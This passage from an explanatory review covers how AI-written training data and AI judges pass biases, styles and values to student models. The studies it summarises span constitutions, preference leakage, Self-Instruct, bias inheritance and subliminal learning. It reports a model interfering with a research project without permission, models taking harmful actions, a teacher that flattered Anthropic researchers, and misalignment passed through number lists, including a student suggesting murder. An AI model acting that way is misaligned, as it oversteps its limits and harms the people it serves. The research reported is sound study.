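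To measure character, the team repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge identify the trait from the answer. This produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The three students' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

The three students may have converged on GLM's idea of a loving assistant, since GLM both taught and judged all three. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that ten sentences are enough to specify a character. Ten sentences don't rank 150 traits, so much of the agreement must come from what the teacher or the students already associated with those sentences. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the results partly circular.

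A weaker model can add unwanted things to the examples it writes. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the 2022 procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers in the second stage. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the helpfulness score also fell by 9.8%. The trained model sometimes ended its answers by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day.

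Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the model's revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The student seems to have learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by removing the emojis and retraining.

### How far the results reach

The most detailed evidence that a writer's reasons help comes from one laboratory, which used its own models, its own constitution and a few tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that other developers may find that undocumented details matter. Their models could not have memorised the test scenarios, because pretraining ended before Anthropic published them. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Lowet and Kurzeja extend the results to other companies' models, but they again used a Claude model as the writer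 and Claude models to grade the misalignment tests.

New scenarios still reveal problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, interfered with a research project without permission in 13 of 20 simulated runs, although it told the team each time.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) got a less encouraging result with an open model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one appealed to the constitution's authority, and one derived the other rules from American interests. The three trained models behaved much alike, and all took harmful actions at least as often as the original model in a test like Kutasov and colleagues'.

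This is evidence against the idea that any reason improves a rule. It is weaker evidence against the idea that good ethical reasons do, since national interest is an odd reason to be honest. The procedure may also matter. The model's answers were filtered but not rewritten, and Kutasov and colleagues also saw little improvement without a rewriting step. The two projects differ in too many other ways to show whether the missing step explains the result.

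### Useful additions that nobody voted for

A constitution can't train a model until someone or something interprets it, and there is good evidence that capable models interpret it well. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. The principle doesn't mention power, so the models must have made that connection themselves. Bai and colleagues had already found that using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores, though many of their 16 principles were similar. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the most important step was having the writer rework the whole answer.

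A single model may also interpret a constitution more consistently than a group of human reviewers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents this as a possible advantage of AI feedback, since human reviewers understand words differently and make mistakes. It also warns that a model which always applies the core meaning of a word may neglect the wider range of meanings that varied human readers would bring to unusual cases.

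The objection is that the public never authorized this interpretation. In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that He and colleagues describe, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on what an AI's principles should be. The developers reworded the winning statements as instructions, and a model then decided what they required in each conversation. People can vote for a principle about being helpful without having a say in whether an assistant should mention food banks or refuse to name a number. Courts also interpret vague laws, but as He and colleagues point out, courts have appeals, precedents and records of what the legislators intended, while constitutional pipelines lack comparable safeguards.

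Removing the writing model's additions would probably remove most of the benefit, and the objection doesn't show that they are bad. But it gives developers a reason to publish the instructions given to that model along with the constitution, as Kutasov and colleagues partly did, and to state more of the interpretation in the constitution itself. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions gave finer control over specific harms.

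For the five rules their models disagreed on most, He and colleagues tried adding instructions on how to read the rule, such as narrowly or broadly. Disagreement generally fell. Many different instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

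## What does the model that judges the examples add?

An AI judge has less freedom than a model that writes examples, because it only decides which of two existing answers counts as better. But a pipeline may collect a hundred thousand of these decisions from one model, and preference training can turn a bias of a few percentage points in those decisions into a strong tendency in the trained model.

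### From two answers to a label

The judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the user's request, two answers labelled A and B, and usually a principle. It replies with a letter, and the pipeline records the corresponding answer as preferred. If the principle is to choose the more helpful answer, the judge has to decide whether "helpful" means brief or thorough.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its choice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles about science, then showed each pair of summaries to four AI judges in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in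 the prompt.

If the pipeline shuffles the order of the answers, a judge's bias towards one position mostly adds noise, because it favours each answer half the time. The bias does more harm if the pipeline always puts one kind of answer first, such as the newer model's, because the student then learns to prefer that model's style. Letting the judges answer "equal" and making them assess each criterion before deciding reduced the contradictions by 44% to 65%.

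Shuffling doesn't control for length. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. When Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to a fixed length budget, the figure fell to 57%. The 74% doesn't prove the judges reward padding, because a longer summary can also contain more facts.

The judge's reading of the principle matters too. He and colleagues found that the lean towards broad readings varied by rule. Their five models gave a broad reading to a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most of them gave a narrow reading to a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. A judge with these leanings could be strict about remote dangers and lenient about insults, even if no developer chose that balance.

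### Preferences from before the preference data

Some judges are reward models, which output a score instead of a letter. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model further on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's leanings remain after this training in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

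The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the top answers were still variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The team found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models. The difference also persisted when the team trained its own reward models on different bases with identical data and settings.

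The difference was moderate, and one-word answers are an artificial test, so it's hard to say how much it would change a chatbot's everyday advice. But the result means that a reward model's values don't come only from the people or models that labelled its data.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

To test whether judges reward a feature for its own sake, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in little besides that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

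They had GPT-4o rewrite one of its own answers to increase one feature, for example by adding technical terms to advice about exercise. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The team compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority view served as the human preference.

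Four reward models disagreed with that majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% for random choice. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

Jargon produced one of the highest rates of disagreement, at over 50%. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, against 20.9% for people, so they seem to have had almost no preference about something that people disliked. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges had a clearer preference for flattery, choosing the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

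The human labels were also noisy. The reported agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about one in six length pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits. Some of the disagreement between models and people on length therefore probably reflects disagreement among the people. For vagueness, the three human judges were the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing.

The team then looked for the source of these habits in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was formatted as a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the specially built pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, which means the models moderately favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

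This fits the idea that reward models turn a mild imbalance in their data into a shortcut, but the correlations can't show that the imbalance caused the shortcut. The jargon result may have a more ordinary explanation, since data split 54 to 46 on jargon would do little to train a model to penalize it.

Further training on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement for list formatting rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within the margin of error, but it illustrates a warning in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) that removing a preference shared by people and models can widen the gap between them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a similar problem with two corrections for length, which more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

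### When the judge is related to the teacher

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, to write training examples and to judge the student trained on them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for the resulting problem, in which a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's data. The judge and the generator can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

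Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

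Here $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that judge $i$ gives its own student, and $\bar W_i$ is the average of the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give that student. If the two students are equally good and the judges are equally biased toward their own students, a score of 23.6% means that each judge picks its own student in about 62% of comparisons.

The table gives average scores on two benchmarks for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, both trained from the model Mistral 7B.

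| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was also large between Llama and Gemini, but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The score only compares two judges with each other, so the near-zero result could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favoured its own student, or that they shared the same tastes and overrated both students.

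The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own student's answers, so they weren't knowingly favouring them. A small classifier trained for the purpose, however, identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had a similar effect. One possible reason, from earlier work described in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), is that judges tend to prefer text they find predictable. A student trained on the judge's own writing will produce a lot of such text.

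When the teacher also judges its student, an inherited bias can look like quality. Suppose a teacher hedges too much and its student learns to do the same. The developer asks the teacher to compare the new student with an older one, and the teacher prefers the familiar hedging. The new student's score goes up, so the developer concludes that the data worked and generates more of it. This process can't distinguish a better answer from one that sounds more like the teacher. The risk is greatest for questions without a definite answer, since Li and colleagues found that judges' bias toward their own students was smallest in subjects such as mathematics.

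When the teachers only labeled pairs of answers and didn't write any, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the teachers' writing. In this experiment, a model passed on much less of its taste by judging examples than by writing them. But the score measures how strongly the judges favor the student's answers, so it could miss a change in the student's values that didn't affect its style.

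### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If an AI judge's bias is consistent, a developer can estimate it from a small sample that people have also labelled, then subtract it. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the hedged answer in 55% of them. On another 1,000 pairs, labelled by both the judge and people, the judge picks the hedged answer 55% of the time and people pick it 49% of the time. The judge's bias is about six points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 49%.

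Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the training loss itself. With $N$ pairs labelled only by the AI judge and $n$ pairs that people have labelled too, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}}\ell(\hat Z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}}w_i\big[\ell(\hat Z_i)-\ell(Z_i)\big]$$

where $\hat Z_i$ is the AI label, $Z_i$ is the human label and $\ell$ is the loss for one pair under direct preference optimisation. The weight $w_i$ allows for differences between the answers in the two sets. If the human-labelled set contains few long answers and the AI-labelled set contains many, each long answer in the human-labelled set counts for more.

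The correction reduces the number of human labels needed only if the judge is fairly good. In the example, an estimate from the 1,000 human labels alone has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If it disagrees on 37%, the standard error is about 2 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge or give it less weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarises a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

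Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the trained model loses compared with an ideal one. Leaving out a common factor, the bound grows with

$$\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)^{1/4}+\left(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4}+\nu^{1/2}\,\|\hat w-w\|$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the model, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\|\hat w-w\|$ is the error in the weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. If the judge disagrees with people twice as often, the second term stays the same only with twice as many human labels. The fourth roots make progress slow, since halving either of the first two terms takes 16 times the data, although stronger assumptions turn them into square roots.

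The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes human preferences, that the trained model is flexible enough to represent them, and that both sets of prompts come from the same source. The human-labelled answers must also cover every type of answer in the AI-labelled set, because a weight can't make up for missing examples. A second method in the paper drops the Bradley–Terry assumption by directly estimating how often people would prefer the new model's answers.

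The team built a different bias into the judge for each of three tasks, so that it agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the labels were trusted. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a reference text.

| Task and built-in bias | AI and trusted labels mixed | With correction | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, favouring the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
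| Summaries, favouring length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, favouring the judge's own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap, though the error bars overlap for dialogue. This is evidence that the method beats mixing the labels when the bias is of a known kind. It is weaker evidence about real human preferences, because the trusted labels came from a sentiment model and Claude Haiku, not from people. The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the trusted labels, which would show whether the AI labels were worth using.

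### Human labellers are biased too

Xia and colleagues' correction treats the human label as the truth, so it would preserve people's biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would reproduce about 57% of the human labels in two large datasets. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people preferred lists about as strongly as the reward models did. Replacing the AI judges with people would have done little to reduce the preference for lists, but it would have reduced the preference for length and jargon. Replacing the chatbot judges would also have reduced the preference for flattery.

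People also differ from one another more than AI judges do, so more of their individual biases cancel out in a large dataset. When a single AI model judges every example, its bias affects the whole dataset.

Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, together they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

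independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where the average correlation was 0.39. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On this and two similar datasets, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5, while Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

That comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If most of them shared a bias, the biased answer would count as correct, and an AI judge without the bias would be marked wrong. The estimate is good evidence that people's individual errors overlap less, but not that people share fewer biases.

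More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right answer 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set of preference pairs. Although the three models come from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

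An AI judge's bias is at least easier to measure than a person's. Zarei and colleagues could show a judge the same two summaries in both orders, and it would not remember the first showing during the second.

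## What do self-instruct corpora pass on?

A *self-instruct corpus* is a training set in which a model wrote the instructions and the answers, starting from a few seed examples. The data therefore reflect the model's assumptions about both what people usually ask and what makes a good reply. An AI judge, by contrast, only chooses between answers to existing questions.

### How Self-Instruct worked

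The method dates from December 2022, when GPT-3 could continue a text but rarely followed an instruction. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wanted to fix this without paying people to write thousands of examples. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. A program then repeated these steps:

1. It drew eight instructions at random, six from the seeds and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and numbered them as a list.
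2. GPT-3 continued the list with up to seven new instructions.
3. GPT-3 decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers.
4. GPT-3 wrote examples. For most tasks it wrote an input and then the answer, but for classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match.
5. A filter removed near-duplicates, malformed examples and tasks that mentioned things like images or graphs. The rest joined the pool.

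The reversed order in step 4 corrected a bias the team had noticed. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote a correct sentence, so nearly every answer was "no error".

The run cost about $600 and produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them and tested it on 119 unfamiliar tasks. The model's score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written demonstrations, scored 40.8.

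One author checked 200 of the generated examples and found only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. Training on the examples still improved GPT-3, probably because it mostly learned what an answer looks like. Before this training, it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and fail to stop.

### Whose tasks, and which duplicates?

Six of the eight instructions in every prompt came from the seeds, so the seeds' influence didn't fade as the pool grew. The run needed at least 7,500 prompts at seven new instructions per prompt, and each seed appeared in more than 250 of them on average.

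The seed tasks came from one group of language researchers at the University of Washington. They include turning down a job offer by email, converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and checking a claim about the US housing market. Another is to decide whether a speaker is a Democrat or a Republican, and in its worked example the Democrat talks about healthcare for all and the Republican about lower taxes. That example was part of the fixed prompt given to GPT-3 to generate inputs for classification tasks. The final corpus has 11,584 classification tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether training led the model to treat users as American by default.

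The duplicate filter measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two instructions share in the same order. If that sequence has $L$ words and the instructions have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

and the filter dropped a new instruction that scored 0.7 or more against any existing one. "Write a letter to your landlord asking for a repair" and "Write a letter to your landlord asking for a refund" share nine of ten words, score 0.9 and count as duplicates. "Suggest ways to lose weight" and "How can I slim down" share no words and both stay. A corpus can therefore pass the filter with very varied wording and still return to the same few concerns.

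The answers averaged 19 words, so the model also learned to give short answers. To see how much the answers mattered, the team kept the questions and had a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite every answer. The model trained on the new answers did 10% better in human ratings.

### Alpaca, and what replaced it

Three months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seeds but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times against text-davinci-003 and lost 89 times. Alpaca was the first widely copied use of the method. It also changed the relationship between teacher and student, because the model learned from the output of another company's finished product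 instead of from its own writing, as GPT-3 had.

One inherited habit was visible immediately. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short answers of text-davinci-003.

Developers have since moved away from both projects' method of letting a model invent most of the requests. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early alternative, in which a model wrote instructions to fit text that people had already written on the web. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) describes three methods now used to train models in languages other than English. The teacher model answers prompts from existing datasets, translates English prompts and answers those, or writes new prompts and answers from a few examples. Only the third resembles Self-Instruct. The paper also measures variety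 by comparing embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, which should place the two questions about losing weight close together.

Other pipelines start from real documents. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,515 documents and had a model change the names and numbers so that a teacher model couldn't answer from memory. The first model then wrote questions, each with a marking scheme of at least seven points. The teacher answered every question with and without the document. A question stayed in the dataset if the teacher earned at least 60% of the points with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points.

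This removes the 175 seeds, but the assumptions remain. The legal documents come largely from American courts, Congress and the Federal Register, and the financial ones from the US securities regulator and central bank. At least five points in each marking scheme must cite specific values from the document. A student model therefore gets many examples of careful extraction and fewer of questioning whether the document is right.

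### Neutral questions, changed biases

Alpaca's prompts are mostly everyday requests, so they are useful for testing what a teacher model passes on when nobody asks about a sensitive subject. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B answer all 52,000 prompts. They then trained three student models, including the two teachers themselves, on each set of answers.

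The test for social bias consists of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people is forgetful. A score of 0 means the model's guesses follow no stereotype, and 100 means they always do. The table shows the sum of the scores for six categories: age, gender, race, religion, disability and nationality.

| Student | Before training | Trained on Llama 2 7B's answers | Trained on Mixtral's answers |
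|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5 | 41.1 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.7 | 55.0 | 63.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.3 | 43.6 | 76.2 |

The largest overall change was a 36% reduction in bias, which occurred when Mixtral was trained on Llama 2 7B's answers. Mixtral became more biased when trained on its own answers. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the answers or from chance. Llama 2 13B also ended up less biased with Llama 2 7B, the less biased teacher, than with Mixtral. But Llama 2 7B became less biased after training on Mixtral's answers.

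Scores for single categories are harder to predict. Llama 2 13B's disability score rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after it learned from Llama 2 7B, whose own score was only 5.7. It also rose, to 10.9, with Mixtral as the teacher, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning on these prompts, regardless of the teacher. Mixtral's age score fell from 24.9 to 16.9, below its teacher's 20.3. The tables give one figure per pairing and no margin of error, so the smaller changes could be noise.

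The students seem to become more toxic more from losing earlier safety training than from inheriting their teachers' toxicity. Five of the six students produced more toxic text than before when given prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Mixtral's worst-case toxicity score rose from 65 to 87 after it was trained on text from Llama 2 7B, which itself scored 72. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models forget some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them on ordinary helpful answers.

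The clearest sign of a passed-on preference appeared when the students judged replies. After Llama 2 7B trained on Mixtral's answers, its agreement with Mixtral about which of two replies was better rose by 13.2%, even though the training set contained no verdicts. The student's original model still influenced its verdicts more than the new data did.

The team could also steer the result by choosing which outputs to train on. For each of about 51,000 text fragments, they collected continuations from five models and kept the least toxic one. Training on these reduced Llama 2 7B's toxicity score from 72 to 43, while training on a random choice from the same continuations left it at about 71. However, selecting for low toxicity also favours refusals, because they contain no insults. In one of the paper's examples, the original model continues an angry political rant, while the retrained one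 declines to write anything with profanity or insults.

### Adding bias on purpose

Bias in ordinary generated data is hard to measure, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled it in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write deliberately biased examples, then trained the same model on a mix of these and real data. The biased examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mix. The real data were professional biographies for the gender experiments and answers to international opinion surveys for the cultural ones.

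The model did worse on tasks that depended on the bias. When it guessed people's professions from their biographies, accuracy rose for men and fell for women, whatever the type or share of biased data. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but generally more for men. It also became worse at recognising misogyny and homophobia, even when only a small share of the data was biased. On less related tasks, such as detecting hate speech in general, a biased share of 10% or 20% usually improved performance. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra examples helped the model generalise.

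The cultural effects differed by group. In the model's stories, the proportion of negative adjectives rose for Arabic culture when 20% or 50% of the data was biased, but fell for Spanish culture at every share of biased data. In hiring recommendations, the gender data alone made the model choose Arabic candidates less often and Spanish candidates more often. Biased data about one trait can therefore change how a model treats people based on a different trait.

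The team also had Llama write biographies from prompts that didn't mention gender. It wrote about more women than men in most of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. Even so, training on these biographies produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. Counting the men and women in the dataset would not have predicted the direction of this effect. When the team repeated the training over several rounds, with half the data generated this way, the pay gap between men and women widened, and the model eventually became worse at identifying professions for every group.

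GPT-4o-mini moved the opposite way. The team replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones, and the trained model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. They speculate that OpenAI's earlier training may have made the model sensitive to gender bias, so that the biased text triggered a correction. Whatever the cause, the reversal means the effect depends on the student model as well as the data.

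Li and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Putting a warning before each generated example that it might be biased worked best for gender bias and for classification. It did less for cultural bias.
- Replacing words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder helped most when only 5% of the data was biased. At higher shares, more of the bias lay in the rest of the text.
- Adding a penalty for any difference between the average embedding of the generated text and that of the real text helped with classification and salaries, but less with hiring.

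None of the remedies worked in every case. The third remedy has a gap, because two datasets can have the same average and still describe women and men differently.

These experiments show the effects of bias that researchers added to the data. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether ordinary generated data would strengthen a shortcut that a model already had. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes if the second sentence only reuses words from the first, so they conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge".

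The researchers expected generated data to raise scores on a general test and lower them on a test built to expose the shortcut. Only one of six versions of Llama 2 7B, which differed in how much earlier training they had, clearly showed this pattern. Real data consistently helped more, or harmed less, than generated data on the second test, but the gap was smaller than expected.

Complete word overlap was about twice as common in the generated examples as in the real ones, but it was hardly a more reliable shortcut. The correct answer was "yes" in 92% of the generated examples with overlap, compared with 90% of the real ones. This may explain why the student model didn't rely on overlap more. When the researchers selected generated examples so that overlap always meant "yes", accuracy fell towards zero on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A feature can thus become more common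 in generated data without teaching the student to rely on it more, as long as it doesn't predict the answer any better.

### The same questions, different teachers

Developers often choose the largest or highest-scoring model as the teacher. Wu and colleagues gave three teachers the same questions and trained the same student, Qwen3.6-35B, on each teacher's reasoning and answers. The scores are the percentages of tasks solved on CL-bench, which tests whether a model can learn from a long document. The lengths are median token counts on the same test.

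| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning | Student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Without this training, the student scored 13.7. The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, though the difference from GLM-5.2's student is negligible. The students closely matched their teachers in reasoning length but not in performance.

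In one test, the model plays Mervin, a grumpy neighbour helping to install a doorbell. His instructions tell him to deflect personal questions gruffly and return to the job. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at home. Both Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8 handled this correctly. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, treated the question as purely practical and broke the rule, while Qwen3.8's student reasoned for 408 tokens and noticed the rule. A strong model can safely reason briefly, just as the driving expert PDM-Lite could safely pass close to obstacles, but Kimi-K3's student copied the brevity without the skill that made it safe.

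A later experiment fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues trained the student taught by Qwen3.8 further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for long reasoning. Its median length fell to 4,012 tokens and its score to 20.9, compared with 24.6 without the penalty. But Qwen3.8 is also from the same model family as the student, which may have made its answers easier to learn from, so the comparison of teachers can't separate the two causes.

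The choice of teacher also affected abilities that the questions weren't meant to teach. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the student scored 57.7 before training, 55.7 after learning from GLM-5.2 and 71.7 after learning from Qwen3.8. Reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap between these two students on CL-bench, where they scored 24.5 and 24.6, but a gap remained on a related benchmark about everyday life that was further from the training data, where they scored 9.1 and 13.8.

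Miranda and colleagues found that a model's size is also a poor guide to how well it teaches. They compared ten teachers in six languages by training 240 students, and ranked the teachers on a mixture of data quality and student performance. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, behind Gemma 3 4B, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. Teachers from the student's own model family tended to do well if they were competent in the language. These rankings measure usefulness, so a highly ranked teacher could still pass on unwanted habits.

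### Answering to another model's name

Some models give the wrong answer when a user asks who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. This suggests they were trained on output from OpenAI's models but doesn't prove it. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a model that, under adversarial prompting, first refused to play a role and then identified itself as Claude. Models can also make up an identity or pick one up from web pages that quote a chatbot.

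The name is also one of the easiest traces to remove. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT models, yet it didn't score highest on the same paper's test for borrowed identities, apparently because its developers had curated the data about its identity. A correct name is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't inherited anything else. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that abstract templates in a student model's writing, a less obvious trace, help identify its teacher from a list of candidates.

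Clean comparisons are becoming harder to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another, so a supposedly independent student model could have picked up its teacher's habits before the experiment began.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the teacher an unusual trait themselves. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes one such teacher, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When questioned, its students often said they were positive towards any AI safety researcher, wherever they worked.

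## Can preferences pass through data that never mentions them?

Shimabucoro and colleagues changed their students' biases with answers to everyday requests, which a careful reader could at least have searched for those biases. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model write only lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists still picked up the teacher's favourite animal. They used the term *subliminal learning* for a student acquiring a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. The work appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

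### Owls in a list of numbers

The main experiment uses two copies of one model, a version of GPT-4.1. A system prompt tells the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short number sequences, with replies such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discards any reply that breaks a strict format, so no words get through. The team fine-tunes the second copy on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt, and asks it for its favourite animal in many ways.

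The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A matched control, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The control rules out training on numbers by itself as the explanation.

Cloud and colleagues got the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about maths problems instead of numbers. They also tried misaligned teachers, which tend to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The students became misaligned anyway, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one student suggested murdering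 him in his sleep, a reply quoted in the title of Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026).

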